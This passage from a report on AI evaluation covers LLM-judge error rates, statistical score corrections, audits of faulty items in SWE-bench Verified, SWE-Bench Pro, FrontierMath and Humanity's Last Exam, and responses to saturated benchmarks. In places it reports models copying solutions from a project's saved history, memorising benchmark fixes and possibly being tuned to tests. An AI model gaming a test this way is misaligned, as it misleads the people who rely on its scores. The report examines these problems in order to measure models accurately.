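| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.53 | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.57 | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.60 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not tested | 0.65 | 51% |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 0.65 | 32% |

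The old judges' macro-F1 fell by 0.10 to 0.17, far more than choosing the best of seven prompts could explain. The most likely cause is that the new answers were harder to judge, perhaps because newer models make subtler mistakes. Differences in how people labelled the two sets could also have contributed.

The old judges' J values average only 0.13 on the new answers, so a true 10-point gap would have shown up as just over one point. If Google had kept the old judges, the leaderboard might have appeared to saturate only because they could no longer distinguish good answers from bad.

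The new judges are better but still weak. Their J values average 0.36, so a true 10-point gap appears as 3.6 points. Their results are also slightly inflated, because Cheng and colleagues picked them from 13 combinations of model and prompt using the same 320 answers used to evaluate them. The top three combinations were within 0.005 of each other, so the choice between them was nearly arbitrary.

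Some of the version 2 results don't fit these error rates. A model with no grounded answers should score about 42%, because the judges accept that share of ungrounded answers on average. But OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. The filter for vague answers may account for part of the shortfall. If it doesn't explain all of it, the judges must have been stricter with these two models than with those behind the 320 labelled answers.

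The change of judges also altered which developers might benefit from self-preference. Google and OpenAI each have a judge in version 2, while Anthropic and xAI, whose models are also on the leaderboard, have none. If the new judges favour their own developers' models by about 3 points, averaging the two judges' scores reduces the bonus to about 1.6 points. That is too small to explain why Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in fourth place, leads Anthropic's best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, by 7 points, but it could easily change the order of models with closer scores.

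The top score fell from 83.6% in the version 1 paper to 74.2% in the version 2 paper, presumably not because models got worse. The two papers scored no model in common, so a reader can't tell how much of the drop comes from the stricter judges. Rescoring a few of the old models' saved answers with the stricter judges would have shown this.

### Correcting scores with a small human-marked sample

A benchmark maker who can't find a better scorer can still estimate how far its scores are off. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a small sample of answers marked by people. Fiedler gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++:

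estimate = H + λ(S − C)

H is the share of the sample that people accept, and C is the share of the same sample that the scorer accepts. S is the share of the reported set that the scorer accepts. The weight λ sets how much to rely on the scorer.

Suppose a scorer accepts 1,720 of a model's 2,000 answers on the reported set, so S is 86%. The makers then have people mark the same model's answers to 200 other items from the same pool. People accept 160 of these, so H is 80%, and the scorer accepts 170, so C is 85%. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 80 + (86 − 85) = 81%. This is the same as subtracting the scorer's 5-point overestimate on the sample from its 86% on the reported set.

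The scorer's figure of 86% has a margin of error of only 1.5 points, which misleadingly excludes the corrected figure of 81%. The 200 human marks alone give 80%, plus or minus 5.5 points. The precision of the combined estimate depends on how often the scorer and the people disagree. If the scorer wrongly accepted 14 answers in the sample and wrongly rejected 4, the margin is 4.4 points, about the same as if people had marked 320 answers instead of 200.

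PPI++ chooses λ to make the margin as small as possible. Here the best value is about 0.7, which gives 80.7%, plus or minus 4.1 points. For a useless scorer, the best value would be near 0 and the estimate would rely almost entirely on the human marks.

Lee and colleagues prefer a method from 1978, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which rearranges the equation for the observed score:

t = (s − f) / (1 − f − m)

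In the example, f is 14 out of 40, or 35%, and m is 4 out of 160, or 2.5%. The corrected score is (0.86 − 0.35) / 0.625 = 81.6%, with a margin of about 6 points. That margin is wider than the one from using the 200 human marks alone, but the makers can reuse the error rates for other models without having people mark those models' answers. Lee and colleagues also show that the method remains accurate when the share of right answers differs between the sample and the reported set, a difference that can make prediction-powered inference inaccurate.

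Reusing the rates is safe only if the scorer has the same error rates on every model, and Fiedler found cases where it doesn't. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On maths questions, the values were 0.67 and 0.64. Fiedler reports a comparison in which correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. An evaluator needs some human marks for each model to check whether sharing the rates is safe, so sharing them saves less human marking.

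Dividing by J doesn't restore the discrimination the scorer has lost. In the earlier example, the Gemini judge reduced a 5-point lead to 1.9 points. Dividing by 0.38 brings the lead back to 5 points, but the standard error must also be divided by 0.38, so the lead is still only 1.3 standard errors. Separating the two models takes more items, more human marks or a better scorer.

### Three grader tests compared

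PaperBench and HealthBench tested their scorers against human marks in 2025. JHealthBench-L, a Japanese adaptation of part of HealthBench, did so in November 2026.

| | PaperBench | HealthBench | JHealthBench-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen scorer | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Human-marked material | Attempts at 5 papers | Answers in 3,671 conversations | 997 criteria in 77 consultations |
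| Scorer's agreement with people (F1) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement between people (F1) | Human marks treated as correct | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Overlap with the reported set | 4 of the 5 papers | Shares conversations | All 77 consultations |

The F1 figures aren't directly comparable. The human marks differ in quality, and PaperBench averages its results across papers.

Starace and colleagues compared five OpenAI models as scorers for PaperBench. The most accurate, o1, had an F1 of 0.84 and cost $830 per paper. They chose o3-mini, which reached 0.83 for $66. Random marking would score 0.49. A difference of 0.01 on five papers is negligible, so o3-mini was a sensible choice, and selecting it from five models probably did not inflate its F1 much.

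PaperBench checks whether an agent has written the right code, whether the code runs, and whether the results match the paper. The o3-mini scorer was less reliable on the code itself than its overall figure suggests, with an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.82 on running the code and 0.94 on matching results. But the agents earned nearly all of their credit for code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them in the main test, met 35.4% of the code requirements (by weight), 1.8% of the execution requirements and 0.7% of the result requirements, so its overall score of 21.0% depends mostly on the least reliable marks.

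The human-marked attempts may also differ from those agents produce. The researchers wrote some from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code. An agent can fail in ways that neither kind does, such as writing plausible code that nothing calls.

HealthBench's human marks come from physicians, who often disagree with each other. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, repeated OpenAI's test on 3,000 of the physician-marked examples. GPT-4.1's marks had a macro-F1 of 0.707 against the physicians' marks, compared with 0.681 for the physicians against one another. *MeditronFO* reports a similar result for Gemma-4-31B on the full set of 29,511 judgements, with 0.698 for the model and 0.672 for the physicians.

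Agreeing with physicians as well as they agree with each other is a reasonable target for a scorer, but two scorers that meet it aren't necessarily interchangeable. Gemma and GPT-4.1 both met it, yet their overall scores for the same model differed by 7 points. One reason may be that the physicians marked only the consensus criteria, while much of the full benchmark depends on criteria that were each written for a single conversation. Gemma gave lower scores than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria but higher scores on the full benchmark. The physicians' marks therefore can't show which scorer is more accurate overall.

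Agnoli and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to score the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Their test supports using the scorer on chatbot answers like those in HealthBench, but it is weaker evidence for using it on AI Overviews, which are a different kind of text.

*JHealthBench-L* has the most careful selection rule, which Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) wrote down before comparing nine scorers. They would rule out any scorer that gave unreadable replies more than 1% of the time or was consistent on less than 90% of the criteria across three runs. Among those not clearly worse than the best, they would prefer one they could run on their own computers.

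Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, had the highest F1 at 0.851, practically tied with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.850 and ahead of GPT-6.1-Sol at 0.795. It did better with its reasoning mode off than on. A newer or larger model is evidently not always a better scorer, so makers need to compare scorers before choosing one.

All nine scorers beat the agreement of 0.756 between two physicians. This sounds better than it is, because the scorers had an easier target. Hisada and colleagues compared the physicians with each other, but compared the scorers with final labels that a panel had settled after reviewing the disagreements. Against those same final labels, the two physicians reached 0.858 and 0.898, both higher than the best scorer. (That comparison favours the physicians somewhat, since the panel started from their marks.)

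Even the winning scorer changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it marked the same answers twice against identically worded criteria. Hisada and colleagues also rescored nine models with a second scorer, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which agreed with the first on 86% of verdicts. Their main comparison, between the translated and adapted versions of the test, came out almost the same with either scorer.

In all three benchmarks, people marked answers to items that are also in the reported set, which the clean procedure does not allow. How much this matters depends on how the scorer will be used. If the items will never change, the scorer has to mark new models' answers to the same items, and answers from other models are a fair test of that. The labelled answers for JHealthBench-L came from three models that were not among the 18 in the main results.

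Tamber and colleagues deliberately use human marks on the reported items. To mark a summary, their FaithJudge method shows the scorer other models' summaries of the same article, with human notes on the errors in each. On FaithBench, this raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 0.56 with the FACTS prompt to 0.81. The annotation is worth the effort when many models will take the same test. But the 0.81 does not measure accuracy on articles without such notes, and it may fall as new models make mistakes that nobody has annotated.

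Testing a scorer on answers from only one model is riskier because the test can't show whether the scorer treats other models differently. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a scorer that its makers tested on 159 answers, all from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Three senior physicians marked each answer independently, which is more thorough than most studies. The makers would accept the scorer if the 95% interval for its macro-F1 included the physicians' average, but this rule is easier to pass with fewer answers because the interval is wider. Hisada and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing scorers by requiring the whole interval for a scorer's difference from the best one to lie above −0.03, so a scorer tested on too little data would fail.

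## Item audits: faulty questions and the effective ceiling

A scorer can read every answer correctly and still give wrong marks, because the answer key may be wrong or the tests may require something that the question never mentioned. Let b be the share of items that reject right answers for reasons like these, p a model's pass rate on the sound items and q its pass rate on the faulty ones. Then

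score = (1 − b)p + bq

A model that can't guess what a faulty item requires has a q near 0, so its score can't rise above 1 − b, the effective ceiling. With 16% of items faulty, a model that solves 80% of the sound items scores about 67%, one that solves 90% scores about 76%, and a perfect one scores 84%. A chart of the best scores over time flattens at 84%, much as it would if models had stopped improving.

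To find faults, experts have to read each item, work out what a right answer looks like and compare it with the key or the tests. This can take hours, so auditors usually start with the items that strong models keep failing. That group will include nearly every item that rejects right answers, but also the items that are simply hard, and the experts have to tell the two apart.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

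SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the project's developers addressed it, and has to write its own fix. To pass, the fix must satisfy two sets of tests that the model doesn't see. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set already pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, to show that the fix broke nothing else.

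Some of these tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for the cause. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. Another team rechecked every fault they reported.

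The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which accept only one way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One task with a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The model must change Pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but the task description doesn't mention it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check anything.

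One task comes from a batch of changes in which the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems with one function. Their tests cover all three problems, but the task description covers only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The three engineers who reviewed each task in 2024 missed both faults. Such faults are easy to miss because the original fix passes the tests. To find them, a reviewer has to think of a different correct fix and notice that it would fail.

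### How firm the 83.6% ceiling is

Subtracting the 82 faulty tasks from the 500 leaves 418, so the effective ceiling is 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, was 2.7 points below that, less than the roughly 3.5 points needed to separate two typical models on a test of this size.

The audit also shows how few tasks in SWE-bench Verified could still separate the best models. If o3 could reliably solve the other 362 tasks, newer models can presumably solve nearly all of them too, so the ranking at the top depended mostly on the 138 that OpenAI audited. Only 56 of those were sound, and the other 82 were faulty.

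The 83.6% ceiling is approximate. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model could still pass some by a lucky guess, and it did not audit the other 362 tasks. Other estimates of the error rate are lower. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts it at 5% to 10%, which implies a ceiling between 90% and 95%.

### Why passing a faulty item is a warning sign

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't in the task description. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and it included the parameter in its code.

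Suppose a model that has never seen the original fix has a 5% chance of guessing such a detail, while a model that has seen the fix passes 60% of the time. One pass then multiplies by 12 the odds that the model has seen the fix. A pass on a fair task is much weaker evidence, because a capable model will probably pass whether or not it has seen the fix.

A model can see the fix without training on the benchmark, because Django's code and release notes are public and any model that learns about Django may learn about `edit_only`. The effect on the score is the same either way, since the model gets credit for recalling the project's history.

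OpenAI also tested for leaks directly by having GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task, using different approaches to draw out memorized text. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the reference fix or specific wording from the task description.

The 31 passes complicate the comparison with the ceiling. On a 500-task benchmark they add 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score rose in six months. If a model scored 80.9% and 31 of its passes were on faulty tasks, it would have solved only about 89% of the sound tasks. Its score would be close to the ceiling even though it had not solved about 45 sound tasks.

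According to *SWE-bench*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview later averaged 93.9% over five trials, well above the supposed limit. Even if it solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82 faulty ones, or 63%. It may have memorised the fixes or been good at guessing what a project's developers would have done, or OpenAI may have classed some solvable tasks as impossible. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so a developer that reports 93.9% should also report the model's results on the faulty tasks.

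Evaluators can keep faulty items as a separate set after an audit, and a model that does unusually well on them deserves a closer look. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) does something similar with wrong answer keys. A model that agrees unusually often with keys that are probably wrong may have learned them from the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the test.

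### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the public split of SWE-Bench Pro instead. It had checked both for leaks and found fewer and milder ones in SWE-Bench Pro. By July, the best score on the split's 731 tasks had risen to 80.3%, and OpenAI had published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

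OpenAI first ran an automatic filter over the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. It then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

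The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the split) broken, while the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation after five months.

Some of the faults resemble those in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that accept only one way of writing the code and descriptions that omit a requirement. Others are misleading descriptions. In an OpenLibrary example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for one space but the hidden test accepted only two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

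If 30% of the tasks rejected every right answer, no model could fairly score more than 70%, so 80.3% looks impossible. But some of the broken tasks have the opposite fault. Their tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. These low-coverage tests raise scores, and an estimate of the ceiling has to leave them out:

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
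| Broken mainly because tests check too little | About 30 | About 69 |
| Tasks that may reject right answers | About 170 | About 180 |
| Effective ceiling | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Faulty tasks a model must pass to score 80.3% | At least 26 | At least 36 |

The two reviews' estimates of the ceiling are much closer than their counts of broken tasks, because most of the 49-task difference comes from low-coverage tests, which don't lower the ceiling. By either count, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 15% to 20% of the tasks that may reject right answers, even if it solved every other task. If it solved 90% of the other tasks, it must have passed about half of the ones that may reject right answers.

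A model could have done that by copying the solution from a project's saved history. Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had done so. A model could also have memorised solutions. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI itself had attached a note about evidence of memorisation to GPT-5.5's score on the test in April. A model might also pass some of the faulty tasks by studying the surrounding code and guessing well.

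### Audits that look at passes as well as failures

Auditing only the items that models fail is efficient, but it misses wrong answers that were marked correct. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the engineers would rarely have reviewed a task whose tests accepted an incomplete fix. An earlier study by Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified, or about 26 tasks. Such faults don't lower the effective ceiling, but they can hide real differences between models, because correct and incomplete fixes both pass.

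A random sample avoids this blind spot. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, an independent software developer posted an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help, and warned others not to switch to it. Lenient tests were among the most common faults. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplied an email address. Another task had the reverse problem, because its tests required a known bug. The project's "is not one of" check behaved exactly like "is one of", and a model that fixed it would fail.

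VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, compared its benchmark with the rival SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each, ran ten model set-ups three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each fix worked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the working fixes and accepted 8.5% of the faulty ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE.

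A perfect model would lose marks only through wrong rejections, so Datacurve's figures imply a ceiling of 76%, almost the same as the one from OpenAI's two reviews. The close agreement is partly luck, because thirty tasks are a small sample however many times the models attempt them, and the 24% wrong-rejection rate has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. The judge can also make mistakes and may share blind spots with the models whose fixes it assessed.

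### FrontierMath's errors

Developers wrote each of SWE-bench's tests to check one particular change, not to grade models. FrontierMath's problems, by contrast, were written by expert mathematicians to test models, and other experts vetted them. Even so, according to a notice dated 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and most of the flags were probably right.

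A month later, after a human review, Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. The errors affected 42% of the original 350 problems. Early human checks had suggested that only about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Epoch AI's announcement.

The old scores didn't reveal the errors. In Tier 4, the hardest level, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. If models couldn't get credit for any of those, the effective ceiling was 62%, well above the 48% that Digital Applied lists as the highest score on the old version. Scores plateau only near the ceiling. Until then, failures on faulty problems look the same as failures on hard ones.

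The order of the models stayed about the same after the corrections, but their scores rose. Digital Applied puts GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 at 35.4% before and 72.5% after. Excluding the two public problems, GPT-5.5 went from 17 right answers out of 48 to about 30 out of 41, a gain of 12 or 13. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, so the corrections could explain nearly all of the gain only if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and got them all right afterwards. The two scores come from different reports, so differences in how people ran the model, or luck, probably contributed.

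FrontierMath also shows that private items can contain errors. Secrecy may have delayed the discovery of those errors, because outside mathematicians couldn't check the problems. FutureHouse reported errors in the biology and chemistry answers of Humanity's Last Exam about six months after that benchmark became public, whereas FrontierMath's errors took about 18 months to come out. But two benchmarks are weak evidence, and making items public doesn't guarantee a prompt audit. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit.

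### HLE-Verified

Because the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, people outside the project could try to repair the whole set. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions into three groups:

- 668 questions were correct as they stood.
- 1,143 had faults that experts could correct.
- 689 remained uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or the question depended on an unstated assumption.

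Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and a question they all kept failing could go back to the experts. People made the final decision, using the models' answers only as a hint. For faulty questions, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and a third group chose one or combined them.

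Some faults were only in the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. When the fault was in the answer, the answer was usually simply wrong. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The task was to give the share of words the second model would accept if both were the same model. The theoretical answer is exactly 100%, but the answer in the key was less than 100%, on the grounds that small rounding differences in the hardware can make the two disagree.

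The researchers then tested models on the text-only questions. The last two columns of this table cover only those whose wording or answer they had changed:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
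| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model's score rose, and the models' ranking on the full set didn't change. GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points overall and 38 points on the changed questions, which implies that these questions made up about 26% of the set. The other models' gains imply similar percentages.

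If a model could never match the original key on those questions, the effective ceiling of the original exam would be about 74%. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, since models answered up to 20% of them correctly before the changes, and some changes only fixed notation. Faults among the uncertain questions would lower it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, which is already about equal to the 74% estimate, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining 26 points measures ability.

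After correction, all five models did better on the changed questions than on the set as a whole, although nobody had tried to make those questions easier. The exam's filter may explain this. It kept only questions that leading models got wrong, so a question with a wrong answer key would pass even if every model answered it correctly.

Suppose 5 of 100 candidate questions have wrong answer keys and models can solve 80% of the other 95. Filtering out the questions that models get right removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19, along with all 5 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, and many of the faulty ones are questions that models could already answer correctly. Any benchmark that selects for model failure has this problem unless experts carefully recheck the remaining questions.

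The corrections might also favour models unfairly. Zhai and colleagues used models' earlier answers when they drafted repairs, so some new answer keys may match the answers models tend to give, even where those are wrong. People made the final decisions, but on very hard questions a plausible wrong answer can persuade even an expert.

### How far auditors agree

There aren't enough experts available to check every item in every benchmark by hand. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) instead used AI agents to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agents reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety.

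Experts reviewed 56 of the major faults the agents reported and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting partial matches. The agents also missed some faults, fully matching 14 of the 21 that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently listed to fix.

The highest fault rates warrant particular caution. The agents reported major faults in 115 of 116 tasks from one safety benchmark and 197 of 200 from another. These benchmarks may be nearly worthless, but it is at least as likely that the agents misunderstood the benchmarks' intended use.

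For the benchmarks discussed above, estimates from different auditors vary widely:

| Benchmark | Auditor | Share judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Wang and colleagues' agents | 4.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 5% to 10% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's engineers | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Wang and colleagues' agents | 11.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI's agents and researcher | 27.4% |
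| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI's engineers | 34.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Wang and colleagues' agents, sample of 500 | 27.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Zhai and colleagues, changed wording or answer | About 26% |

The close agreement on Humanity's Last Exam is reassuring, although the two groups counted slightly different things. The audits of the coding tests probably disagree because the auditors had different material. In these runs, the agents read only the task files, while OpenAI's reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro could also study failed attempts. A failed attempt that looks correct is strong evidence of an unfair test. When Wang and colleagues gave their agents records of failed attempts on eight benchmarks, the share of tasks found to have major faults rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points.

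That extra evidence can also mislead, because an agent that knows a model failed a task may look harder for faults in it. Discarding tasks that models failed raises scores even if the tasks were fair, so the 9.9% rise that the researchers report on SWE-bench Verified after removing flagged tasks is not a reliable measure of how much the faults had lowered scores. The researchers did test whether the models' failures were driving the additional reports and concluded that they weren't.

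Cheaper methods can narrow the search for faulty items. Land used item response theory to flag suspicious items from models' answers alone. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or subjective key, compared with 3% of the rest. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that agents can audit 50 complex tasks with five models for under $15. Its agents found 12 faults in one scientific benchmark, and the benchmark's makers later confirmed them. At that price, makers could check every item before release and have experts review only the suspicious ones.

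### Auditors with a stake in the result

OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got the 80.3% score, according to a web page that collects scores on the test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

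Other auditors had interests too. Datacurve was promoting a competing benchmark, and Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose own Qwen models were among those they tested. (Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points from their corrections, near the low end of the range, so there is no sign that they favoured it.)

The main conclusion about SWE-Bench Pro doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. The independent developer had reached it five months earlier, with nothing obvious to gain. A second volunteer checked the whole public split and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The upper figure is close to what OpenAI's reviews imply.

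The details are harder for outsiders to check. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its findings on both coding benchmarks but identified only a few of the tasks it had judged faulty. Nobody else can therefore recalculate the scores on the sound tasks alone, or see whether the faults hurt some developers' models more than others. FrontierMath's corrections are also mostly hidden, because the problems are private. Zhai and colleagues, however, released every question with its label and any changes, so experts can point to any correction they think is wrong.

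## Reports from practice: what evaluators do when a test is saturated

Correcting faulty items raises a benchmark's effective ceiling, but models eventually reach the new ceiling too. The benchmark's maintainers can then retire it, keep only its hard items, write a harder version, measure something other than the share of items passed, or return to human grading.

### The tests Artificial Analysis replaced

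Version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis lists 14 others as legacy evaluations, and five of those have a close successor in the index:

| Legacy test | Test in version 5 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | HLE-Diamond | A refined set of 1,000 questions |
| CritPt | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 of the new version's 70 physics problems |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Larger tasks and stricter grading |
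| Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench Hard | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | A new version with 66 tasks |
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and four others | No direct successor | |

Some of these tests, such as MATH-500, were plainly saturated. But a test on the legacy list isn't necessarily saturated, since evaluators also drop tests when a better version comes out or, as with SWE-Bench Pro, when models have been copying the solutions.

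The retired tests without a successor are mostly sets of short questions and small programming problems. In the new index, tests that let the model use tools carry 70% of the weight. In some of these, the model changes the code of real software projects or produces the files for an office assignment.

These tasks are harder to saturate but also much more expensive to write, so there are fewer of them. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. A score of 50% on a single run of 66 tasks has a margin of error of 12 points either way. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which narrows the margin somewhat but can't make up for having so few tasks. Averaging nine tests into one index helps more, as long as readers don't use the individual tests to rank models with close scores.

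### Keeping only the hard items

Cutting CritPt v2 from 70 problems to 40 takes the least work of these repairs because it requires no new problems. It also makes the gaps between models look bigger. If Models E and F both solve all 30 easier problems, and E solves 20 of the 40 hard ones while F solves 16, they score 71% and 66% on the full test but 50% and 40% on the hard subset. The gap grows from about 6 points to 10.

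The evidence that E is better hasn't changed. If E alone solved seven of the hard problems and F alone solved three, E's lead is about 1.3 standard errors on either version, because items that both models pass don't help to separate them. But running 40 problems costs a good deal less than running 70, and the evaluator can spend the savings on repeated attempts or new problems.

Selecting hard items by looking at which ones models fail causes two problems. Faulty items collect in the subset, as they did when Humanity's Last Exam filtered out questions that models could answer. The models used for the selection will also score lower than equally good models tested later, because the subset keeps items they failed by bad luck and excludes items they passed by good luck. Evaluators can avoid the second problem by running those models again on the selected items and reporting only the new results.

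### FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0

Writing a harder version takes far more work, but it can restore real discrimination. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also runs FrontierCode, a test of whether a model's code is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on the old and new versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
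|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

The first six models in the table span 7.6 points on the old version and 21.6 on the new one. The best score on the old version is 54.6%, so it looks more stagnant than saturated. Artificial Analysis lists 132 tasks for the new version. If the old version had the same number, Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index would fall from 0.89 on the old version to 0.30 on the new one.

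Most of the new spread is GPT-6 Astra's 14.2-point lead over Grok 4.7. That lead is convincing by Wang's rule of thumb, under which two models that score around 45% on 132 tasks need a gap of up to about 8.5 points to be told apart. The top two models are only 2.7 points apart, and the next four are all within 4.7 points of each other. FrontierCode 2.0 therefore separates two leading models from a group well behind them, but it provides little evidence about the order within either group.

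Cognition made the tasks larger and the grading stricter at the same time. The reference solutions alter 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than in version 1.1. The tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria, and a solution that fails any of these scores zero. Some of the criteria test thoroughness, for example whether a model told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere. Either change could have spread the scores out, and the published results don't separate their effects.

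SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth, so Cognition evidently didn't design the new version to favor it. SWE-2 lost 26 points, while models that had scored slightly below it on the old version lost 19 to 23. Its developers may have tuned it, deliberately or not, to tasks like the old ones, but the difference could also be due to chance or a weakness on larger tasks. As with OpenAI and FrontierMath, one of the competitors holds the private items, so SWE-2's scores warrant more caution than the others.

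More than 20 open-source developers spent over 5,000 hours on the 132 tasks in version 2.0, at 40 hours or more per task, the same as in the first version. The best model already scores 45.5%, so the new version may not remain useful for more than a year or two.

### Measuring reliability, time and cost

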